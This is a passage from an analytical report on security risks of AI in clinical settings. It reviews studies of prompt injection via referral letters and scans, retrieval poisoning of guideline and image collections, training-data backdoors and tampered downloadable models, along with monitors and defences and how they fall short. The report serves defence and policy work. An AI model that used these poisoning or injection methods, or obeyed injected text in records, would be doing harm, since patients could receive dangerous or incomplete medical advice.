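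Without extra defences, attacks placed in the question produced severely harmful answers in 64% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. Attacks placed in a document did so in 2% to 64% of cases, with a median of 22%. Less serious failures were far more common. For example, Qwen-2.5-32B gave a severely harmful answer in only 1.6% of the document attacks, but an at least moderately harmful one in 59.4%. Medical training offered no obvious protection, since the four models with the highest rates of severely harmful answers from document attacks were all medical models.

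These percentages are less precise than they look. Only 1,226 of the benchmark's 9,697 items contain an attack, and the published totals imply that Lee, Jang and Choi tested each model on just 67 attacks in questions and 64 in documents. A second AI model graded the answers, and 27% of its verdicts were in an unusable format. The researchers counted those as the worst outcome, which may have inflated the rates.

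The benchmark also assumes that the model has already retrieved the malicious document. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) criticises most earlier experiments for this assumption, because an attacker who plants a document in a large collection can't be sure that an ordinary question will retrieve it. The criticism applies to a decision aid that searches thousands of guidelines, but it matters much less for a referral letter, which the summariser opens because it belongs to the patient.

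### Tests and sightings outside the laboratory

Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, has published direct attacks on two clinical products in use. Its report *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* says that Mindgard's testers made a telehealth chatbot write a clinical note tripling a patient's dose of OxyContin, an opioid, and that the note was forwarded to a real doctor. Doctronic also renews prescriptions in a pilot programme in Utah, but the testers used its public chatbot, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026).

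Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (2026) that the Utah system works differently. It gets the medication list from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. If so, lying to the chatbot would achieve much less, but the system would depend more on the record, where an indirect injection would be.

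The other product was an AI scribe. In *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, Mindgard claims that its prompts bypassed the scribe's safeguards and produced output resembling clinical decisions. A clinician who does this to her own scribe mostly puts her own notes at risk. The result would be more worrying if text in a patient's letter could do the same.

Some web pages already contain indirect injections, which are instructions written for AI systems that read the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most followed a few recurring templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. The survey covered websites in general and doesn't measure how many medical pages or hospital records contain such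 text, but a decision aid that searches the web could encounter it.

### How well the defences work

Input filters look for suspicious instructions before the model reads them. Hauke and colleagues cite a survey that puts the filters' detection rate at 60% to 80%. Lee, Jang and Choi built a simple filter in which a small language model rewrites the user's question. It reduced severe harm from attacks in the question for all 13 models, but the lowest rate was still 50.7%. A similar filter for retrieved documents helped eight models, made no difference to three and made two worse. Lee, Jang and Choi describe these filters as diagnostic tools, not finished products, so a commercial filter may do better.

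Other defences try to keep instructions separate from data. Lee, Jang and Choi strengthened the system prompt by telling the model to give the prompt's instructions priority over retrieved documents. Severe harm from document attacks fell from 26.6% to 10.9% for MedGemma-27B but rose for eight of the 13 models, mostly by only a case or two. This approach is weak because the warning is just more text in the same sequence as the documents. Software can defend more firmly against forged markers by converting any that appear in a document into ordinary characters, but that wouldn't stop a plain-English paragraph disguised as a style guide.

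Clusmann and colleagues tried to prevent the attacks with an ethical instruction, a second model that supervised the first, and both together. Only Claude-3.5 Sonnet clearly benefited. With the ethical instruction, the share of attacks on it that succeeded fell from 64.8% to 27.8%.

Checking a model's output doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's wording, but Hauke and colleagues found that it works poorly against omissions. They had a second language model judge the answers without seeing the letters. Answers with a missing diagnosis contain nothing suspicious, and the judge flagged almost none of them.

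Hauke and colleagues then gave the judge a description of the clinical model's internal state, the long lists of numbers it produces at each step as it writes. The description came from a separate model, which other researchers had trained to translate such numbers into English. During training, a partner model had to reconstruct the numbers from the English alone, which rewarded informative descriptions. For the tampered letters, the descriptions often mentioned an imposed reassuring tone.

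| Attack on 50 letters (Gemma-3-27B) | Flagged from the answer | Flagged from the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Omission, disguised paragraph | 2 | 49 |
| Omission, forged markers | 1 | 45 |
| Drug promotion, disguised paragraph | 12 | 39 |
| Drug promotion, forged markers | 0 | 7 |

The monitor raised a false alarm on one clean letter in 50 for each task. It was poor at detecting the drug attack with forged markers, which had also worked every time. On Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, the monitor again caught nearly all the omissions. For the drug attack with forged markers, it flagged six tampered letters and six clean ones, so it was no use against that attack.

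A hospital may not be able to use this monitor, because the monitor needs access to the model's internal numbers, which vendors of closed models don't normally give customers. It also adds a lot of computation to every answer. Hauke and colleagues haven't yet tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

Many hospitals would rely on clinicians to catch what the software misses. Two physicians reviewed 234 of the Gemma answers and, like the automated judge, flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses. They had instructions describing the kinds of manipulation to look for, which a busy specialist wouldn't have, but they couldn't check the original letters as a specialist could. They detected drug promotion in the image cases much more often, flagging 87% of the answers to the disguised paragraph and 74% of those to the forged markers. Many of those answers cited an institutional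 prescribing note, which revealed the attack.

Hauke and colleagues did not test two measures that directly target omissions. The important one to test is giving doctors the summary and the original side by side. A simple program could also compare the summary with the pharmacy's medication list and flag any drug missing from the summary.

### HSCC's controls and the five tests

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide tells hospitals to monitor for security events such as prompt injection and to enforce "runtime guardrails", which apply security policies while a system is in use. It also recommends testing with representative clinical scenarios before launch. According to the healthcare email company Paubox, the guide calls for generative AI systems to sanitise inputs, validate outputs and ground their responses in retrieved information.

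A hospital could follow this advice and still be open to the referral letter attack. The wording lets a team sanitise only what users type, leave letters, faxes and scans unscreened, and validate output with a judge like the one that caught two omissions in 50. Grounding makes a model answer from supplied documents, which helps against invented facts but not when those documents contain the attack. The guide's appendix on the OWASP risks is the natural place to specify which inputs hospitals should screen and what an output check should compare.

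Lee et al. and Zhang et al. want regulators to require adversarial testing before such systems reach patients. That could help with surgical software, which the FDA would probably treat as a medical device. It would do less for summarisers and scribes that fall outside the FDA's authority, so hospitals would have to require the tests in their contracts.

The tests for revising guidance give different results for hidden text in a record and for messages altered in transit:

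| Test | Hidden text in a letter or scan | Patient's message altered in transit |
|---|---|---|
| Works on current systems | Shown on models, but not on hospital products | Shown on 2025 flagship models, but not on hospital products |
| Realistic access | Yes, for anyone who can send a document | Harder, because the attacker must compromise the browser or chat software |
| Serious harm could pass the human check | Probably | Yes, if no clinician reviews the chat |
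| Shared weakness | Yes, across many developers' models | Yes |
| Control exists | Partly | Yes, through ordinary browser and software security |

The altered messages give HSCC little reason to write new AI guidance, because securing the route between the patient and the model is conventional security work. Neglecting that work would expose a hospital to more serious problems than prompt injection.

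Hidden text in records comes closer to justifying a revision, but it doesn't yet pass the first test. The newest models in these experiments date from 2025, and the researchers gave them documents directly. Newer models may resist better. In the surgical study, Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted better than Gemini 1.5 Pro but still lost 30 percentage points of accuracy. To settle the question, testers would need to send altered letters through a hospital's real intake system into several current summarisers, and let doctors work with the full chart.

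HSCC needn't wait for that experiment before clarifying, with a small change in wording, that input sanitisation covers documents and images as well as typed text.

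## What happens when the documents a model relies on contain false medical claims?

A document can mislead a clinical AI system without containing any instructions. Suppose someone adds a page to a hospital's guideline library saying that a certain type of nodule needs another scan in a year, when the genuine guideline recommends a biopsy. The hospital's AI decision aid retrieves the page and repeats its advice. A prompt-injection filter that looks for commands would miss the page because it is ordinary medical prose. To catch it, a filter would have to check its advice against the correct recommendation.

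False medical claims can enter a model's document collection deliberately, through retrieval poisoning, or by accident, through a mistaken chart entry or a bad study. The model may be just as likely to repeat the accidental errors as the planted ones.

### How a planted document reaches the answer

Before anyone asks a question, the RAG software cuts the documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When the specialist asks about follow-up, the same embedding model turns her question into a vector. The software compares it with the stored vectors, often by taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. It then adds the closest few passages to the language model's input along with the question.

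This calculation measures resemblance and doesn't check whether a passage is true. "Repeat the scan in a year" and "arrange a biopsy" could score about equally well, because both are about managing a lung nodule. To change the answer, a planted document has to get into the collection, rank among the closest passages, and make a claim that the language model will repeat. The best evidence on each step comes from different experiments.

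### How often models miss a false recommendation

Omar, Sorin, Wieler and colleagues tested the last step in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Two physicians took real discharge notes and added one invented recommendation to each, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*. One altered note recommended cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus. The researchers also used 140 false claims from public forums and a set of simulated cases. They asked each model whether the text contained incorrect or invented medical information, and counted a claim as accepted if the model did not flag it.

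Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the lead institution's announcement, reports nine models and more than a million prompts. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reproduces a text from the Lancet, reports 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. The larger figures are probably right for the published paper, and the rates below correspond to them. The rates by source come from Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements*, and most of the other rates come from Science-Based Medicine.

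| What the model was asked to check | False claims accepted |
|---|---|
| All sources, neutral wording | 32% |
| Discharge notes, neutral wording | 46.1% |
| Reddit posts, neutral wording | 8.9% |
| All sources, "a senior clinician endorses this" | 35% |
| All sources, warning of dire consequences if ignored | 34% |
| All sources, "many people support this" | About 12% |

A senior doctor's endorsement raised acceptance by only three percentage points, so an attacker gains little by inventing one. The source of the false claim made a much bigger difference. Dennstädt interprets the gap between discharge notes and Reddit as a sign that models are more likely to accept claims written in formal clinical language. That may be partly right, but the two sources also contained different falsehoods. The discharge notes included a claim that cold milk helps a sore oesophagus, which sounds harmless,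 while the Reddit posts included a claim about rectal garlic. The simulated cases also had a low acceptance rate, although physicians had checked that they were realistic, which suggests that a clinical setting alone doesn't explain the 46% acceptance rate for discharge notes.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false claims. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. The difference matters to hospitals that run small models on their own computers to keep records on site. GPT-4o, the best performer overall, still accepted 10.6%. Models tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question.

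The study doesn't show how often a summariser would pass on a false recommendation. Omar and colleagues told the models to look for errors, which a summariser doesn't normally do, so the real rate could be higher. It could also be lower, because a short summary might leave the recommendation out. The researchers also gave each model the text directly, so they didn't test retrieval.

One proposal is to fine-tune models on small sets of falsehoods labelled as false, by analogy with immunisation. This might work for common myths, but it would be less useful against a claim that someone invents for one hospital's document library.

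### Getting a planted case to the top of the search

In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker who can't predict doctors' questions can still get a planted document retrieved. In the systems they used, the user submits a chest X-ray or a microscope image of tissue. The software finds the most similar image in a collection, and a language model answers using the report stored with that image.

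The attacker in this experiment can add image-report pairs to the collection but can't see users' queries, the search results or the language model's internals. They need a sample of images like those in the collection, which Yang and colleagues say an outsider could extract by querying the system. They must also be able to get the vector that the search software's image encoder produces for a given image. That is easy if the hospital uses a public encoder such as CLIP, one of the three encoders in the study.

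Chest X-rays look much alike, so their vectors form dense groups. The attacker picks a real image and changes its pixels very slightly until its vector sits near the middle of a group. The image still looks normal, but the search software now treats it as similar to many patients' scans. In one example, the share of queries that returned a planted image in the top five results rose from 0.01% to 5%. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues planted 40 images at a time, always less than 1% of the collection. When they raised planted images to 8% of the collection, the search returned one for almost every query.

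Yang and colleagues put the falsehood in the report attached to the image. They changed points on which doctors might reasonably disagree, because models often correct blatant errors or refuse to answer. For example, they changed an "acute" finding to "chronic", viral pneumonia to fluid on the lungs, or an immediate CT scan to follow-up in six months, which would be a serious delay for a patient with lung cancer.

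Across five models, the attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78% (probably percentage points, judging by the detailed results). The effect varied widely. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5's score for classifying colorectal tissue fell from 92 to 77 with one encoder and to 69 with another. Its score on yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays fell by at most two points.

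These averages include queries for which the search returned nothing false. When the search did return a planted case, GPT-5 scored 50 on a harder set of X-ray questions, compared with 73 on the clean collection and 61 with no retrieval. The comparison is rough because the affected queries may have been harder to begin with, but it suggests that using a poisoned collection can be worse than using no retrieval.

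The systems in the main experiment gave the model only the closest case. A product that gives it the five closest would often include genuine cases too, and the model might detect the conflict between them and a planted case. But the planted case would then only have to rank in the top five.

Yang and colleagues tried three ways of cleaning the collection before the search. Two grouped the images or the texts and removed suspicious clusters and outliers, and the third removed pairs whose image and text didn't match. None much changed how often the search returned planted images. All three are designed to detect odd entries, but the attack produces unusually typical ones. The researchers report that the attack also survived stronger filters applied during the search. They didn't test checking where each entry came from, which wouldn't require the entry to look unusual.

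The images do little harm without the false text. When Yang and colleagues kept the altered images but restored the honest reports, performance recovered. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, found much the same with a wider range of material. They planted reports that denied real findings, synthetic chest X-rays, and pairs in which the image contradicted the report. They measured the results with the F1 score, which falls when a system misses correct answers or gives wrong ones. On one set of X-rays, the score of the medical model LLaVA-Med-1.5 changed as follows:

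- Clean collection: 58.0
- Synthetic images only: 59.1
- False reports only: 53.7
- Images and text combined: 47.1

The combined attack apparently replaced 35% of the collection, far more than an outsider could insert unnoticed. The paper's abstract also gives the model's lowest score as 51.36, which doesn't match the paper's results. Yang and colleagues provide better evidence of what a few entries can do.

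### Who can add to the collection

In Zuo and colleagues' scenario, the attacker adds false entries in a routine update, through a user's contribution or an automatic feed, without breaking in. How realistic this is depends on what the system searches.

| Collection | Who could add a false claim | What access control achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Local protocols | Staff with editing rights, or someone using their account | Keeps out most intruders, but not a careless or malicious editor |
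| Published research | Anyone who can publish a paper or upload a preprint | Very little, if the aid imports the source automatically |
| The vendor's index | The vendor's staff and suppliers | Depends on the vendor's own controls |
| The patient's chart | Other hospitals, referring doctors, the patient, and AI scribes whose drafts clinicians sign | Little, because these sources are supposed to contribute |

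An experiment with an invented disease shows how easy the second route can be. In early 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg uploaded two fake studies of the disease, "bixonimania," to a preprint server, according to Mind Matters' *AI chatbots fronted a fake eye disease and told everyone about it*. Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* reports that several popular chatbots later suggested it as a possible explanation for sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time. A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cited the fake preprints and was retracted only after *Nature* made inquiries, according to the newsletter AI Central.

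AI Central attributes the chatbots' answers to their training data, so this may not be a case of retrieval poisoning, but false claims could reach a retrieval system by the same route. A decision aid that imported preprints would have collected both fakes, and one limited to journals could still have picked up the *Cureus* paper.

### Would HSCC's controls stop it?

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide allows only people who need training and operational data to access it, using role-based permissions and multi-factor authentication. It requires automated checks and human review for data anomalies, and calls full traceability from the original source to the model's output essential. Changes to data also go through a process that includes testing and a clinical and security review.

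These controls would stop a stranger from logging in and editing a protocol, but they do less against false information that arrives by an authorised route. Nobody needed a stolen password to post the bixonimania preprints, and a referring doctor can send a wrong medication list in the course of her normal work. Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that automated anomaly checks can miss entries built to look normal. Once someone knows a document is false, traceability can show which answers relied on it, but it doesn't detect the error.

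Clinical review of changes is the most useful of these controls for a guideline library, because a respiratory specialist would probably notice a page that recommended a scan in a year instead of a biopsy. But the wording doesn't make clear whether a new document counts as a data update. A hospital that reviewed only the vendor's software releases and added new articles overnight without checking them could reasonably claim to have followed the advice, as could one where a clinician approved every new page.

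No committee could review every letter before it enters a patient's chart. Charts contained errors long before AI, and doctors learned to live with them, which is a fair reason not to treat every wrong entry as an attack. But a doctor who reads the chart herself can see that a drug allergy comes from a ten-year-old form or an unfamiliar clinic. An AI summary that states the allergy as fact leaves out that information. Showing the author and date next to each claim would restore it.

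Retrieval poisoning largely meets three of the five tests for revising guidance. An attacker could realistically get the access needed to poison research literature and charts, although the image attack requires more skill and the ability to add dozens of cases. Models from many developers share the weakness. Seriously harmful errors could also get past human review, perhaps more easily than those caused by hidden instructions. A specialist who opens a tampered referral may find the drug that the summary left out, but if she opens the false guideline page, she will find the same false advice with a respectable-looking citation.

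The first test is the main obstacle, because neither study used a hospital's product or measured whether clinicians would act on the answers. Omar and colleagues tested models without retrieval, and Yang and colleagues used research collections. The fifth test, a workable control, is only partly met. A hospital can restrict its decision aid to sources that a named clinician has approved, but new research would then reach the aid later. These studies also did not measure how many false documents such a reviewer would catch.

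That evidence is too limited to justify new requirements for RAG systems, but it is enough for HSCC to state that the review of data changes applies to every document added to a guideline library, including those from automatic feeds. Any new guidance on charts should wait for a trial. Testers would add one false but plausible entry to a test patient's imported record, run the record through several current products, and measure whether doctors catch the false entry more often when the summary shows who wrote each entry and when.

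## How much tampered training data does it take to corrupt a medical model?

A hospital can undo retrieval poisoning by deleting the false page. Data poisoning is harder to reverse, because the false material changes the model's parameters during training, and deleting the source doesn't undo those changes. In laboratory tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of every size tested. Making a model give bad advice to every patient probably takes many more. The amount depends on where the attacker gets in and on whether the bad behaviour needs a trigger.

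### Three ways in

Developers start by pretraining a language model on a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. Anyone who can publish a web page might get text into that collection, although they can't be sure the developer will collect it or keep it after filtering.

Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as answering questions about discharge notes. The attacker needs access to whoever assembles those examples, which could be the vendor, the hospital or a contractor. An attacker can also fine-tune a public model and offer the result for download.

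The third way to corrupt a model is through hospital data. If a vendor retrains its CT classifier on its customers' scans, a technician who labels those scans can mislabel them without breaking into any system. Federated learning extends this risk to groups of hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, who combines them into a shared model. This keeps patients' records private, but it also prevents the other hospitals from inspecting the data a dishonest member used.

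### General damage and backdoors

Some poisoning makes a model worse for everyone. A classifier trained on mislabelled scans misses more cancers, and a tester who has correctly labelled scans of the same kind can measure the loss. A backdoor can escape that test unless the scans contain the trigger. Khan, Nawaz and colleagues express the attacker's objective as a formula in *BAPLe++* (2026):

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(f_\theta(B(x)),\,\eta(y)\big)$$

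Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ measures how far its answer is from the label in the training data. The first sum covers the clean examples, $D_c$, and is small when the model gives each input $x$ its correct label $y$. The second covers the poisoned examples, $D_p$, where $B(x)$ is the input with the trigger added and $\eta(y)$ is the label the attacker wants. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the total, so the model learns to be accurate without the trigger and to give the attacker's label when the trigger is present. If an attacker has slipped poisoned examples into someone else's dataset, the developer's ordinary training carries out this minimization.

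Khan and colleagues planted backdoors in four medical image models by poisoning 5% of small training sets (32 images per class). On one set of COVID-19 X-rays, the tampered MedCLIP model was 81.3% accurate on clean images, compared with 82.2% for an untampered version. When the trigger was added to an image, the tampered model gave the attacker's chosen label 99.6% of the time. Across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of triggered images. Accuracy on clean images usually changed little, but in one case it fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, which a buyer should notice.

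This attacker needs access during training and again later to put the trigger into a patient's scan. The trigger combined a small square patch in the corner of the image, which a radiologist might notice, with noise too faint for a person to see.

Text models can have backdoors too. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on four clinical models that predict whether a patient will die in hospital. *SCOUT* (2025) presents attacks whose triggers look like normal clinical language, including one attack that pushes diagnoses towards hypertension. Defences that look for out-of-place words missed these attacks, but the detector proposed in the same paper caught them.

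### False articles in the pretraining text

Alber and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of poisoning pretraining data in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to the US patient-safety agency's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (AHRQ PSNet, 2025). Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, using 2,000 articles. Harmful answers to adversarial prompts then rose by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

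The poisoned models did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, and NYU Langone, the university's health system, reports that common benchmarks could not detect them. A vendor therefore can't rule out poisoning by pointing to good benchmark scores. The experiment doesn't establish how often a specialist would get bad advice, because the 4.8% rise is modest and she wouldn't normally type adversarial prompts.

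Alber and colleagues also developed a check that compares a model's answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the known links between them, such as which drug treats which disease. The check flags claims that don't match any known link. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Together, those figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm.

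The check depends on the graph being correct. Developers build such graphs from medical literature. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could corrupt them with machine-written text. Checking the claims in an answer also wouldn't reveal a warning the model had left out.

### Why more clean data may not help

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a backdoor can need far less than 0.001% of the training text. On a corpus of one trillion tokens, that share is ten million tokens, or about 20,000 articles of the length Alber and colleagues used. Larger models would be safer if an attack always needed that share.

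In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each designed to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

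The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. That number stays the same as the corpus grows, while 0.001% of the corpus keeps increasing:

| Training corpus | 0.001% of the corpus | 250 documents as a share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 120,000 tokens | 0.0035% |
| 100 billion tokens (Alber and colleagues) | 1 million tokens | 0.00042% |
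| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 2.6 million tokens | 0.00016% |
| 1 trillion tokens | 10 million tokens | 0.000042% |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the largest corpus in the experiment had 260 billion tokens. The first row shows that a fixed percentage can also underestimate how many documents an attack needs. For the smallest model, 0.001% would be about 71 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed.

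This experiment is a limited guide to the risk in hospitals because its backdoor was harmless. It made the model produce gibberish, and a doctor would see immediately that a summariser doing this had broken. A dangerous medical backdoor would have to make a model give believable advice that was wrong only for certain patients. Souly and colleagues leave open whether such complex behaviour needs more documents. They also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that makes a commercial model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and the backdoor slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text.

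Fine-tuning did produce a more harmful backdoor, which made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer dangerous requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

One likely reason is that the clean data never contradicted the backdoor. If a trigger phrase appears only in poisoned examples, the model can learn one behaviour for the phrase and another for everything else. But when false medical articles have no trigger, true articles on the same subject contradict them. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 250-document figure to the kind of misinformation that Alber and colleagues planted.

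### Changing a model's advice through fine-tuning

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, poisoned models without a secret trigger. They are a different team from the Yang group that planted chest X-rays in image collections. They took 1,200 discharge notes from a research database. For each patient, they generated a normal and a harmful answer to three requests for advice, on a COVID-19 vaccine, a drug and diagnostic tests. They fine-tuned the models with answers for 1,000 of the notes and kept the other 200 for testing.

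| Advice on the test notes | GPT-4o, clean data | GPT-4o, poisoned data | Llama-3.3-70B, clean data | Llama-3.3-70B, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The drug attack promoted taking ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. The models also gave plausible reasons for their bad advice.

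The poisoning was hard to detect from scores on medical exam questions. On the MedQA benchmark, GPT-4o scored 80.2% after poisoned training on the drug task and 80.8% after clean training. The largest drop was on PubMedQA, from 67.7% to 61.2%. But a clean model trained for the diagnostic-test task scored only 61.6% there, so the poisoned model's score would give a buyer no reason to suspect tampering.

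A hospital could still have caught these models easily by testing them on the task it planned to use them for. The poisoned models gave the harmful advice in response to ordinary questions, although Yang and colleagues introduce poisoning as an attack with triggers. A pharmacist who tried the poisoned GPT-4o on 20 real notes would expect to see the dangerous drug combination about 12 times. General benchmarks missed the problem because they tested other tasks. The hospital's own test could miss a true backdoor, which produces harmful advice only when the trigger is present.

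The attack also needed a lot of poisoned data. The models gave more bad advice as the poisoned share of the training set rose, and for CT and X-ray recommendations the effect levelled off only at about 75%. The training set always had 1,000 notes, so 75% also meant about 750 poisoned notes, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number. The result is still consistent with clean answers counteracting poisoned answers to the same question when no trigger distinguishes them.

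Yang and colleagues looked for ways to recognise a poisoned model and found that, in Llama-3.3-70B, the parameters added by fine-tuning tended to have larger values after poisoned training than after clean training. This difference is hard to use in practice without a clean version of the model for comparison. Shrinking the largest values reduced the success rate of the X-ray attack from 100% to 72%, but helped less on tasks where the attack was stronger.

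Rewording the question worked better at first, cutting the average success of the fine-tuning attack by about 43 percentage points on GPT-4o and 17 on Llama. When the attacker included reworded questions in the training data, the reduction shrank to about 10 points on GPT-4o, and the defence no longer helped on Llama.

### Tampered models offered for download

An attacker who publishes a finished model doesn't have to get data into anyone else's training set, and may not need training data at all. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights, its main parameters, was enough to insert false biomedical facts. The model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks. The experiment covered 1,025 false facts.

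Someone still has to choose the tampered model. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a tampered model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. A hospital that never uses the site could still be exposed if its vendor builds a product on a model from there.

The tampered part can also be a small add-on. Khan and colleagues left the main image models unchanged and hid their backdoors in a learned prompt, a short list of numbers that adapts a model to a task. Developers can share these prompts as files. A backdoored prompt can even work on a model it wasn't designed for. Attacks built on MedCLIP remained almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, but those built on BioMedCLIP lost much of their effectiveness on MedCLIP.

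Khan and colleagues tried to repair a suspect prompt by training a replacement on a small set of clean images while pushing it away from the original. On the COVID-19 X-rays, this cut the backdoor's success rate on MedCLIP from 99.6% to 5.1%. But with a different model and one set of tissue images, the repaired prompt still gave the attacker's label 66.6% of the time. They have not yet tested the repair against an attacker who expects it.

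Developers commonly protect downloads with hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. A signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file with that fingerprint. If an intruder swaps the model on the vendor's server, the hospital's check fails and staff know not to install it.

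If a model was poisoned before the vendor signed it, every hospital's copy will still pass the signature check. Hashes of training data have the same limit. If a technician labels a cancer as harmless and the archive then hashes the record, the hash proves only that the false label hasn't changed since. Detecting such tampering requires a different check, such as having a second radiologist read the scan or testing the finished model on cases the supplier has never seen.

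### Insiders and shared hospital data

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) consider who could poison hospital data. They combine findings from 41 earlier studies with eight hypothetical attacks and report no new experiments. They mainly suspect people with routine access, such as radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators.

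In one example, 50 hospitals train a shared model, each with 20,000 records. If one hospital contributes 250 poisoned records, they make up 0.025% of the training data. Automated checks would struggle to find so few, and a radiologist who reread 1,000 random records would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing one. In federated learning, she couldn't open the other hospitals' records. The coordinator can discard unusual-looking model updates, but an attacker can keep a poisoned update within the normal range.

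Abtahi and colleagues conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI regardless of dataset size, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The evidence for hospitals is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Much of the image evidence comes from everyday pictures. Their summary lists clinical documentation as the application for one group of language-model results, but those experiments used standard language datasets.

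The fixed number is particularly doubtful for the scenario in which 250 images make a classifier miss pneumonia in a particular demographic group. The trigger is membership of the group, and the clean data also includes scans of its members. If the group accounts for 5% of a million images, the model will train on about 50,000 of its members' scans, nearly all correctly labelled, and these would probably outweigh the 250 mislabelled ones. A rare mark that appears only on the poisoned images would better match the experiments behind the estimate.

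In another scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics with invented symptoms. AI scribes record the visits accurately, and the hospital later trains other models on the notes. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but they have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent. An attacker would also have to trust hundreds of accomplices to keep quiet. Still, the scenario shows that training data can be false even if nobody has tampered with the hospital's computers.

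Abtahi and colleagues describe all eight scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. Alber, Souly, Yang, Khan and their colleagues ran their experiments in laboratories, so none is a confirmed poisoning of a model in clinical use. A real case could be hard to recognise, because staff might take the errors for ordinary mistakes or known bias. Abtahi and colleagues' estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months is also a judgement.

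They suggest running several vendors' models, or old and new versions of the same one, and investigating where they disagree. This could expose a problem confined to one supplier, but it would miss poisoned public data that all the models were trained on. Nobody has yet validated the set-up or worked out what it would cost a hospital.

### What HSCC should ask for

Attack catalogues already include data poisoning. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) matches it to existing entries in NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS. ATLAS has separate entries for publishing poisoned datasets and for publishing poisoned models. The recent experiments mainly change estimates of how much effort an attack takes.

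The access limits, anomaly checks and traceability in HSCC's governance guide also cover training data, so they are useful to a hospital that trains its own models. They wouldn't keep out the technician whose job is to label scans, but once someone discovered her false labels, the hospital could trace everything she had contributed and retrain the model without it.

A hospital that buys a model usually can't apply these controls, because the vendor holds the data. The five tests give different results for each way in:

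| Test | False text on the web | Tampered model or add-on | False records from a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on current systems | Shown on research models | Shown on research models and GPT-4o, but not on hospital products | Mostly inferred from other fields |
| Realistic access | Yes to publish, but the developer must collect the text | Yes, if a vendor or hospital chooses the file | Yes, if the vendor trains on those records |
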